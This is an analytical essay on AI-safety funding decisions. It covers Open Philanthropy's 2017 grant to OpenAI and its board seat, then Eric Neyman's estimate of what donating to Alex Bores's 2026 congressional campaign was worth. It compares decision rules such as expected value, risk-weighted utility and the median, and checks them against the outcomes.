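Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked.

Open Philanthropy argued that if AI powerful enough to transform society arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on safety. It also thought planning ten years ahead was very hard, so a close relationship with a leading developer seemed more useful than any one line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to push for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact",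 an approach known as hits-based giving.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged some doubts. OpenAI had launched with the aim of distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might reduce the risks, or increase them if some breakthroughs needed guarding. It expected more disagreements with OpenAI. But it didn't discuss in its published reasons whether the grant could speed up AI. It may have considered this privately, since it wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult".

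Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations most worth getting close to. It talked to other AI labs and safety groups before deciding, but some of its expert advice came from OpenAI employees.

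### The objections that spring

Within weeks, Benjamin Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the money was making the problem worse. He thought that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to take its time over safety, and that a credible rival would make both hurry. Publishing results would also help less careful groups catch up. But he thought it more likely that neither organisation was close to building superintelligence, in which case OpenAI was drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups that worked directly on alignment.

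Hoffman returned to the subject in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), where he argued that OpenAI had received more than money for the seat. Some people had called the seat cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars OpenAI expected to have. But if OpenAI didn't need the money, Hoffman reasoned, it must have been getting something else, and he thought that was an endorsement. Someone deciding a year later where to put resources for AI safety would see Open Philanthropy's name next to OpenAI's and assume the experts approved.

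The blogger Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone close to both organisations, doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, because it already had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. Hoffman replied that either the grant made OpenAI substantially bigger, which was bad if OpenAI increased the risk, or it didn't, in which case what Open Philanthropy really gave in exchange was its endorsement.

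The money may have mattered more than the 3% suggests, because that is a share of what donors had pledged, not of what OpenAI had received. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million a year was roughly a third of its budget. Hoffman's dilemma also leaves out the good Karnofsky might do on the board, which was Open Philanthropy's main reason for the grant.

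### What became of the seat

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic with her brother and other former OpenAI staff. She is now Anthropic's president, as 80,000 Hours noted in its interview with him. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board the same year.

On 17 November 2023 Toner, Tasha McCauley and two other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The episode also hurt people who had nothing to do with it. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* regretted that so many people now wrongly believed effective altruists had attempted a coup.

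OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned it into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Such a company must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them. At the time of the change, the foundation owned 26% of the company and Microsoft owned roughly 27%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025) valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion and announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against AI risks. Not For Private Gain's *November update* points out that the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. In return, it received its shares and a right to more if the share price rises enough.

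By late 2026 OpenAI was one of the most valuable companies in the world. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Altman then ruled out a listing that year, as The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported, and OpenAI turned to private investors. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) put the new money at more than 350 times the 2017 grant.

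### Did it do good, harm or very little?

Karnofsky defended the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel recorded before the board crisis. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had set important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, because the grant had given Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions at a crucial time.

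That is a reasonable distinction, but he gave no example of a decision that the seat changed, and board meetings are private. He was also defending his own choice. He still believes in working from the inside, and in 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for others to adopt and by trying out policies that regulators could later require.

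Hoffman's warning about a race looks more plausible now than it did in 2017. ChatGPT set off intense competition, however much RLHF contributed to that. But blaming the grant would require showing that OpenAI released ChatGPT sooner because of Open Philanthropy's money or endorsement. The endorsement could have mattered more than the money if it persuaded talented people to work at OpenAI, where they might have made its systems safer or only more powerful.

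Others thought OpenAI would make little difference to the race. Andrew Schreiber, commenting on Hoffman's first essay, argued that a race was already under way and that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had done far more to start it. He thought governments in Asia wouldn't forget the humiliation. Another commenter listed large research groups at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, all older than OpenAI. Without the grant, OpenAI might have looked for investors before 2019 or asked its founders for more of what they had pledged.

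The argument that the grant had little effect is fairly convincing for the money, but weaker for the board seat and the endorsement. Nobody has published good evidence on the effect of either.

### What the odds would have to be

No one has published probabilities for the grant, but it is possible to work out what each rule would require. Suppose, as with RLHF, that each lost year of preparation adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that success for the seat, such as a policy that stops OpenAI from releasing a dangerous system, would cut the risk by ten points. Both figures are invented, and the second is generous. If the grant is certain to bring powerful AI forward by the time shown, each rule favours it only when the chance of success is higher than this:

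| Time lost | Expected value | REU on the world, r(p) = p² | REU of the difference made, r(p) = p² | Median of the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4% | 50% |
| One month | 0.8% | 0.8% | 9% | 50% |
| One year | 10% | 10% | 32% | 50% |

Someone who maximises expected value would accept a lost week for a 1 in 500 chance of success. So would a donor who is cautious about the outcome for the whole world, because only the overall chance of survival matters to her. A donor who is cautious about the difference she makes herself would need more than twenty times that chance. Someone who judges by the median outcome would make the grant only if success is more likely than not, since otherwise the median outcome is the lost time.

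The seat could also backfire, perhaps by reassuring people who would otherwise have pressed OpenAI harder. If it has a 1% chance of adding ten percentage points of risk, the threshold for a lost week rises from 0.2% to 1.2% under expected value, and from 4% to 15% for the donor who is cautious about the difference she makes.

Open Philanthropy's stated reasoning fits an expected value approach, and its "relatively small chance" could easily have exceeded the lower thresholds. Pooling the grant with others wouldn't have helped a more cautious funder much, because by Hoffman's count it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so those grants couldn't have offset a serious failure.

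### How the median misses a likely disaster

Judging a bet by its median outcome looks very strict in that table, but it can also be dangerously lenient. Unlike most safety projects, a board seat at a leading developer will probably have some effect, so its median outcome could be modestly good even though its worse outcomes include a disaster.

Take an invented grant with a 60% chance of modest good (+10) and a 40% chance of disaster (−100):

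- Expected value: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −100) = −34
- REU with r(p) = p²: −100 + (0.6² × 110) ≈ −60
- Median: +10

Someone who judges by the median would make this grant, and would still make it if the disaster were −1,000,000. They would be ignoring a 40% chance of catastrophe, just as they would have ignored the earlier 2% chance of great good.

Considering the whole world doesn't fix this. If the two outcomes raise a 90% chance of survival by one percentage point or lower it by ten, the grant cuts the overall chance of survival to 86.6%, but the median outcome is still survival. The 30% quantile would reflect this disaster, but not one with a 29% chance.

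This pattern is a risk for anyone who funds safety work inside AI companies. The likely result is regular meetings and small improvements, which can make a partnership look successful while the company becomes more dangerous.

### What hindsight can show

Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that grants like this go badly 20% of the time or 40% of the time. If one grant then goes badly, she should put about 67% on the 40% figure, up from 50% but far from certain. This assumes she can tell whether a grant went badly. If her judgments are right only 70% of the time, judging that this one went badly should raise that probability only to about 55%.

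Events in November 2023 could have reversed a verdict on the OpenAI grant within a week, though they didn't change how good the decision had been in 2017. On 18 November, a board with safety-minded members had just removed the head of the leading AI company, which looked like a lot of influence for $30 million. By 22 November he was back and two of those members were leaving the board.

Hindsight is more useful for checking the assumptions behind a decision. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, though this raised the stakes of failure as much as those of success. Its expectations about governance were less accurate, since the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep him out when the staff sided with him.

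Karnofsky set a fair standard when he told Patel that it would be irresponsible to act on a mistaken theory that a little more homework would have exposed, but that unintended side effects are part of life. Speeding up AI was a foreseeable side effect, since Hoffman described it within weeks of the announcement. Leaving it out was a serious gap in the published case for the grant. The decision itself had the same gap only if Open Philanthropy didn't discuss this side effect in private either.

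Judging funders only by results would also discourage hits-based giving. If a funder loses her reputation over a visible failure but suffers nothing for a missed opportunity, she will stop making long-shot bets. But this is a much better defense of grants that achieve nothing than of grants that do damage.

### Terms that could have limited the damage

Open Philanthropy could have paid only for safety research, which is what OpenAI first asked about. That would have helped less than it seems, because OpenAI could have moved its own money to other work, and the grant might not have come with a board seat.

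Open Philanthropy only partly staged its grant. It paid by the year and planned informal annual reviews, with a deeper one before any renewal, but it didn't say that a bad review would stop the next payment. It could have named in advance the events that would stop payment, such as OpenAI shutting directors out of safety decisions. Withholding a payment can't undo an endorsement, which takes effect the day it is announced. To address this, Open Philanthropy could have promised to publish its reviews and to say publicly if it lost confidence in OpenAI.

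Exit terms would have mattered most. The grant was still running when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. A contract could have required Open Philanthropy's consent for that step, or given Open Philanthropy the right to name Karnofsky's successor.

Donors who rely on the courts instead may fail. Elon Musk, another early donor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jury never considered whether he was right. The verdict also left open whether donors to a nonprofit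 AI lab can challenge such a conversion, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out. California's attorney general had more success, obtaining safety conditions in return for approving the 2025 restructuring.

The invented grant shows what such terms are worth under each rule. Suppose any set of terms makes the partnership less useful, so the good outcome falls from +10 to +8. Suppose also that early warnings let the funder leave in time in half of the cases that would have ended in disaster, so those cases score 0, and that exit terms make the disaster a tenth as bad.

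| Terms | Expected value | REU with r(p) = p² | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −34 | −60 | +10 |
| Early warnings | −15 | −33 | +8 |
| Exit terms | +0.8 | −3.5 | +8 |
| Both | +2.8 | −0.7 | +8 |

A funder who maximises expected value would make the grant only with exit terms. A cautious funder who looks at the difference she makes would still turn it down, though only narrowly if she could get both. Either funder would give up the whole +10 to halve the chance of disaster. Someone who judges by the median would refuse to give up any of it, because the median reflects what she gives up for the terms but not the harm they prevent.

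A funder also has to secure such terms while the grantee still needs the money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was offering about a third of OpenAI's annual budget, which gave it some bargaining power, although OpenAI might have gone to other donors rather than accept strict conditions. The same $30 million would give a funder no such power over a company that can raise $11 billion in a single round.

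## A bet with its numbers written down: donating to Alex Bores's campaign

Open Philanthropy never published odds for its OpenAI grant. In October 2025 Eric Neyman, who ranks political donations by how much they might improve the long-term future, published odds for a much smaller bet. His post, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated how much a donation would raise Bores's chance of entering Congress, and how much a win would lower existential risk. The election took place eight months later, so the bet's result is also known.

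Alex Bores is a member of the New York State Assembly and a former software engineer. He sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. The version the legislature passed required companies that spend more than $100 million training a model to follow a safety plan, report safety incidents to the state, and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The governor signed a weaker version in December 2025. By then Bores was running for the Manhattan seat of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary is almost certain to win the seat.

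Small donors have an unusual advantage in politics. No individual could give Bores more than $7,000, half of it for the primary, and charities can't give to candidates. *Coming around to political donations*, written by someone who gave to Bores, argues that individuals can therefore fill a gap that most charitable money can't. The writer now plans to give mainly through political donations.

### From dollars to votes to survival

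Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning. The favourite was Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had worked for Nadler. In Neyman's model a donation matters only if it turns a narrow loss into a win, and he worked out the price in four steps:

- About 90,000 people vote in this primary. He put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.
- One more vote would cost the campaign about $300. So $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or roughly $190,000 per point.
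- Money given on launch day would do 2.5 times as much, because a strong start attracts endorsements. That lowers the price to about $75,000.
- A super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on an election but can't coordinate with a candidate, might spend more against Bores if he raised more. Neyman took 10% off the effect for this, which brings the price to about $85,000.

He gave a 50% chance that the true price lay between about $40,000 and $170,000.

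The value of a win rests on four guesses:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

Neyman thought existential risk would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI rather than unwise ones. He gave Congress a tenth of the responsibility for those decisions, and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later reach a more powerful office, such as a cabinet post.

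Multiplying the two halves implies that $85,000 donated on launch day lowers existential risk by 2 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that saves about 16,000 lives on average, at around $5 each. A single $7,000 donation lowers the risk by about 1 in 6 million.

### Checking the estimate

Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the first half of the model using ranges instead of single numbers. For donations made later in 2025, Neyman had put the cost at $105,000 per point, and Dickens got a 50% interval of $36,000 to $380,000. He inferred that Neyman's own interval would have been $49,000 to $210,000.

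Most of the extra width comes from the cost of a vote. A short search found one study that put it at $145 in elections between 1990 and 2000, and an experiment in which campaign mail won one vote for every twelve households. The experiment's result would make votes implausibly cheap. Dickens thought $300 was reasonable for New York, but his 50% interval for the figure spans a factor of ten.

He also said the 10% allowance for opposing money "seems too low to me", but he kept it because he had nothing better. He was reassured by a mistaken belief that super PACs can't advertise directly for or against a candidate. They did so heavily in this race.

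A wider range doesn't by itself make the donation a worse bet. If a percentage point is equally likely to cost $36,000 or $380,000, then $85,000 buys either 2.4 points or 0.2, an average of 1.3. The optimiser's curse is a better reason to lower the estimate, since Neyman had picked Bores as the best political opportunity he knew of. Dickens didn't address the second half, though he pointed out that someone would still have to model how a representative changes legislation and how legislation changes the risk.

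Neyman revised his figures twice. In December 2025 he rated donations to Bores about 25 times as good as donations to standard AI safety charities, or 10 times for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover. By April, in his *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), he had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30%. But he now thought that $3,500 would add only a little over 0.01 percentage points to that chance, about a quarter of what his October figures implied. It was too late to benefit from an early show of strength, and outside groups were spending so much that further advertising had less effect.

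### Applying the rules

One unit here is a one-in-a-million cut in existential risk. A win for Bores is worth +200, and an $85,000 donation raises his chance of winning by one percentage point. The donation's expected value is therefore +2, so someone who maximises expected value would donate unless they knew of a better use for the money. The median is 0, because 99 times out of 100 the donation doesn't change who wins.

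For a donor who is cautious about the difference she makes, r(p) = p² turns the 1% chance into a weight of 0.01%, and the score drops to +0.02. That is still above zero, but a safer option could now score higher. If we use Neyman's ratio of 25 to 1 and assume that the charity in that comparison is certain to deliver, she scores the charity at 1 and Bores at 0.25, so she gives to the charity. With the milder r(p) = p^1.3, she scores Bores at about 6 and gives to him. Few safety charities are certain to deliver anything, so a realistic comparison would favor Bores more than this one does.

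Her score also depends on which gifts and which outcomes she counts. Thirteen people giving the $7,000 maximum could together supply the $85,000. If each counts only her own gift, she has a 0.08% chance of deciding the election, and adjusting for caution cuts the gift's value more than a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold. If she counts only preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance falls to less than one in a million before she squares it.

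A cautious donor who looks at the whole world still gives, because the donation slightly raises the chance of survival.

But so far the donation can't do harm. Neyman's 10% allowance covers only opposing money, which makes a win less likely without leaving the world worse off than before. Suppose the donation also has a 2% chance of raising existential risk by 1 in 10,000 (−100), perhaps by discrediting the cause:

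(0.01 × 200) + (0.02 × −100) = 0

That cancels the whole gain. The table varies the chance of harm. In the whole-world column, survival is worth a million units and its probability starts at 90%.

| Chance of harm | Expected value | REU of the difference made, r(p) = p² | Change in the world's REU, r(p) = p² | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +0.02 | +3.6 | 0 |
| 0.5% | +1.5 | −0.98 | +2.7 | 0 |
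| 1% | +1 | −1.97 | +1.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | −3.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | −2 | −7.82 | −3.6 | 0 |

The donor who is cautious about the difference she herself makes refuses once the chance of harm passes about 0.01%, and hardly any political donor could promise to stay below that. For the other two rules that respond to harm, the answer depends on whether a 2% chance is realistic. That 2% has to be the chance that this particular $85,000 does damage beyond what AI money does to politics anyway. It seems high for a dozen individual donors, but less far-fetched for the groups that went on to spend millions.

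### How the money could backfire

Neyman did allow for the harm of counter-spending. He thought there was an 80% chance that the super PAC Leading the Future would attack Bores however little Bores raised, and that an extra $1 million on launch day would add 5 percentage points to that. The group favours light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it named Bores as its first target. In the Associated Press report *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) described the attacks as a response to Bores's legislation. Groups partly funded by Anthropic came to his defence afterwards. That order of events suggests the early donations did little to provoke the attack.

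The attacks may have helped Bores. Neyman thought so by April, because they brought him national press coverage that House candidates rarely get. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin is not neutral, and polls can rise for other reasons. *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that when both camps shared polls with Transformer in March, each camp's polls showed its own ads working.

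Escalation looks more worrying across the whole field than in one race. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that Leading the Future was a reaction to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. If he is right, political work for AI safety helped create a well-funded opponent that can fight in every later election.

Partisanship could do damage in two ways. First, it could hurt donors, because political donations are public and a Republican administration might refuse to hire people who gave to a Democrat. Neyman put a 50% chance on some future administration doing this, and a 20% chance on a technical researcher then missing out on a job because of a donation. Since few such researchers want government jobs, he thought the typical one should still give. He called it a close call for people in AI governance. One commenter thought he was worrying too much, because in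 practice nobody looks up donations.

The wider danger is that AI safety becomes one party's cause. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the biggest spender for Bores, has supported five Democrats and no Republicans, though it is part of a larger network. But Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race on the day of the New York primary.

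Voters might also distrust AI money whichever side it comes from. At a debate, Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, accused Bores of being in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", as Fortune reported. The accusation had some basis, since by early June Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 and OpenAI employees $57,500, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Nobody has published evidence on whether these donations lost him votes.

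Electing Bores could also have done harm. One reader of Neyman's post worried that, because Bores had called safety "the pro-innovation position", he would resist a ban on the most advanced AI if one ever became politically possible. On that view, his election would make strict rules less likely even as it helped moderate ones pass. The reader didn't think the remark was decisive, since politicians often have to talk that way.

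### The result

Bores lost the Democratic House primary in NY-12 on 23 June 2026. CBS News projected Micah Lasher as the winner (*Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). With 98% of scanners reporting, Lasher led Bores by 39% to 35% (City & State, *Micah takes Manhattan*, 2026).

Most of the AI money in the race supported Bores, who lost. Election filings collected by Transformer show that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him, and Transformer's *Think Big* page shows that Think Big, a subsidiary of Leading the Future, spent $8.16 million against him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million for Bores from all the pro-safety groups. A super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, the winner, as NOTUS reported in *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked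 Successor Wins New York Primary*.

In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". But he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Rogelberg reports that he pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores.

Neyman's estimate of 1 in 5,000 is the value of having Bores in Congress, but a donation could only replace one representative with another. If Lasher does half as much for AI safety as Bores would have done, electing Bores instead is worth 1 in 10,000, and donating $85,000 reduces the risk by 1 in a million instead of 2 in a million. A 1% chance of the harm in the table would then cancel that benefit. Neyman could have allowed for this in October, when he already thought Lasher was the most likely winner.

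In a news story reposted by Encode AI, Brad Carson, who co-leads the Public First network behind Jobs and Democracy PAC, called his side's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". He said pressure from his groups had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. But Kovacevich told Fortune that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and couldn't.

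Many supporters had worried less about losing the seat than about the message a defeat would send to other politicians. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, posted in June when prediction markets gave him a 41% chance of winning, warned that a defeat would teach politicians not to cross the AI companies. Transformer had also expected other Democrats to become more fearful if he lost. So far there is little sign of this. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result when Axios asked for comment, and Axios concluded that challenging the industry wasn't proving politically toxic.

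*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First called the losses a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. They are weak evidence either way, because voters were mostly concerned with other issues. A survey that Rogelberg cites ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues.

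### What one defeat can teach

Neyman always thought Bores would probably lose, so the loss barely counts against him. Someone who had thought Bores's chance of winning was equally likely to be 20% or 5% should now be about 46% confident in the 20% figure, down from 50%. Bores also got a larger share of the vote than the roughly 25% Neyman expected in October.

The four-point margin was about 3,600 votes if turnout was near its usual 90,000. By the October figures, $85,000 donated on launch day was worth about 625 votes, so it would not have changed the result.

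The $300 price of a vote didn't hold for the super PACs. At that price, $15 million would have bought 50,000 votes, but 35% of the usual turnout is only about 31,500. Neyman never claimed it would hold at that scale, and in April he had already allowed for diminishing returns.

Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in 2022 on preventing pandemics. His largest donor was the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, but he got only about half as many votes as the winner. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* suggested that a little seed money helps a candidate more than a large sum. That fits Neyman's view that launch-day money is worth the most, but neither Flynn's race nor Bores's tested it. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's congressional bid* attributed much of Flynn's loss to his weak local ties, a problem Bores didn't have because he had already won local elections.

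The 1 in 5,000 figure remains untested because Bores never reached Congress. It is also the part of the estimate that most needs testing. Dickens could look up how much other campaigns had spent per vote, but there is no similar record of how much one member of Congress changes the chance of human extinction.

The result doesn't show which rule is best either, since a donor using any of them would have expected the money to change nothing. Donors would need to make 69 independent donations like this one to have a better-than-even chance of changing the result of at least one election. Neyman expected a candidate this promising about once a year at most.
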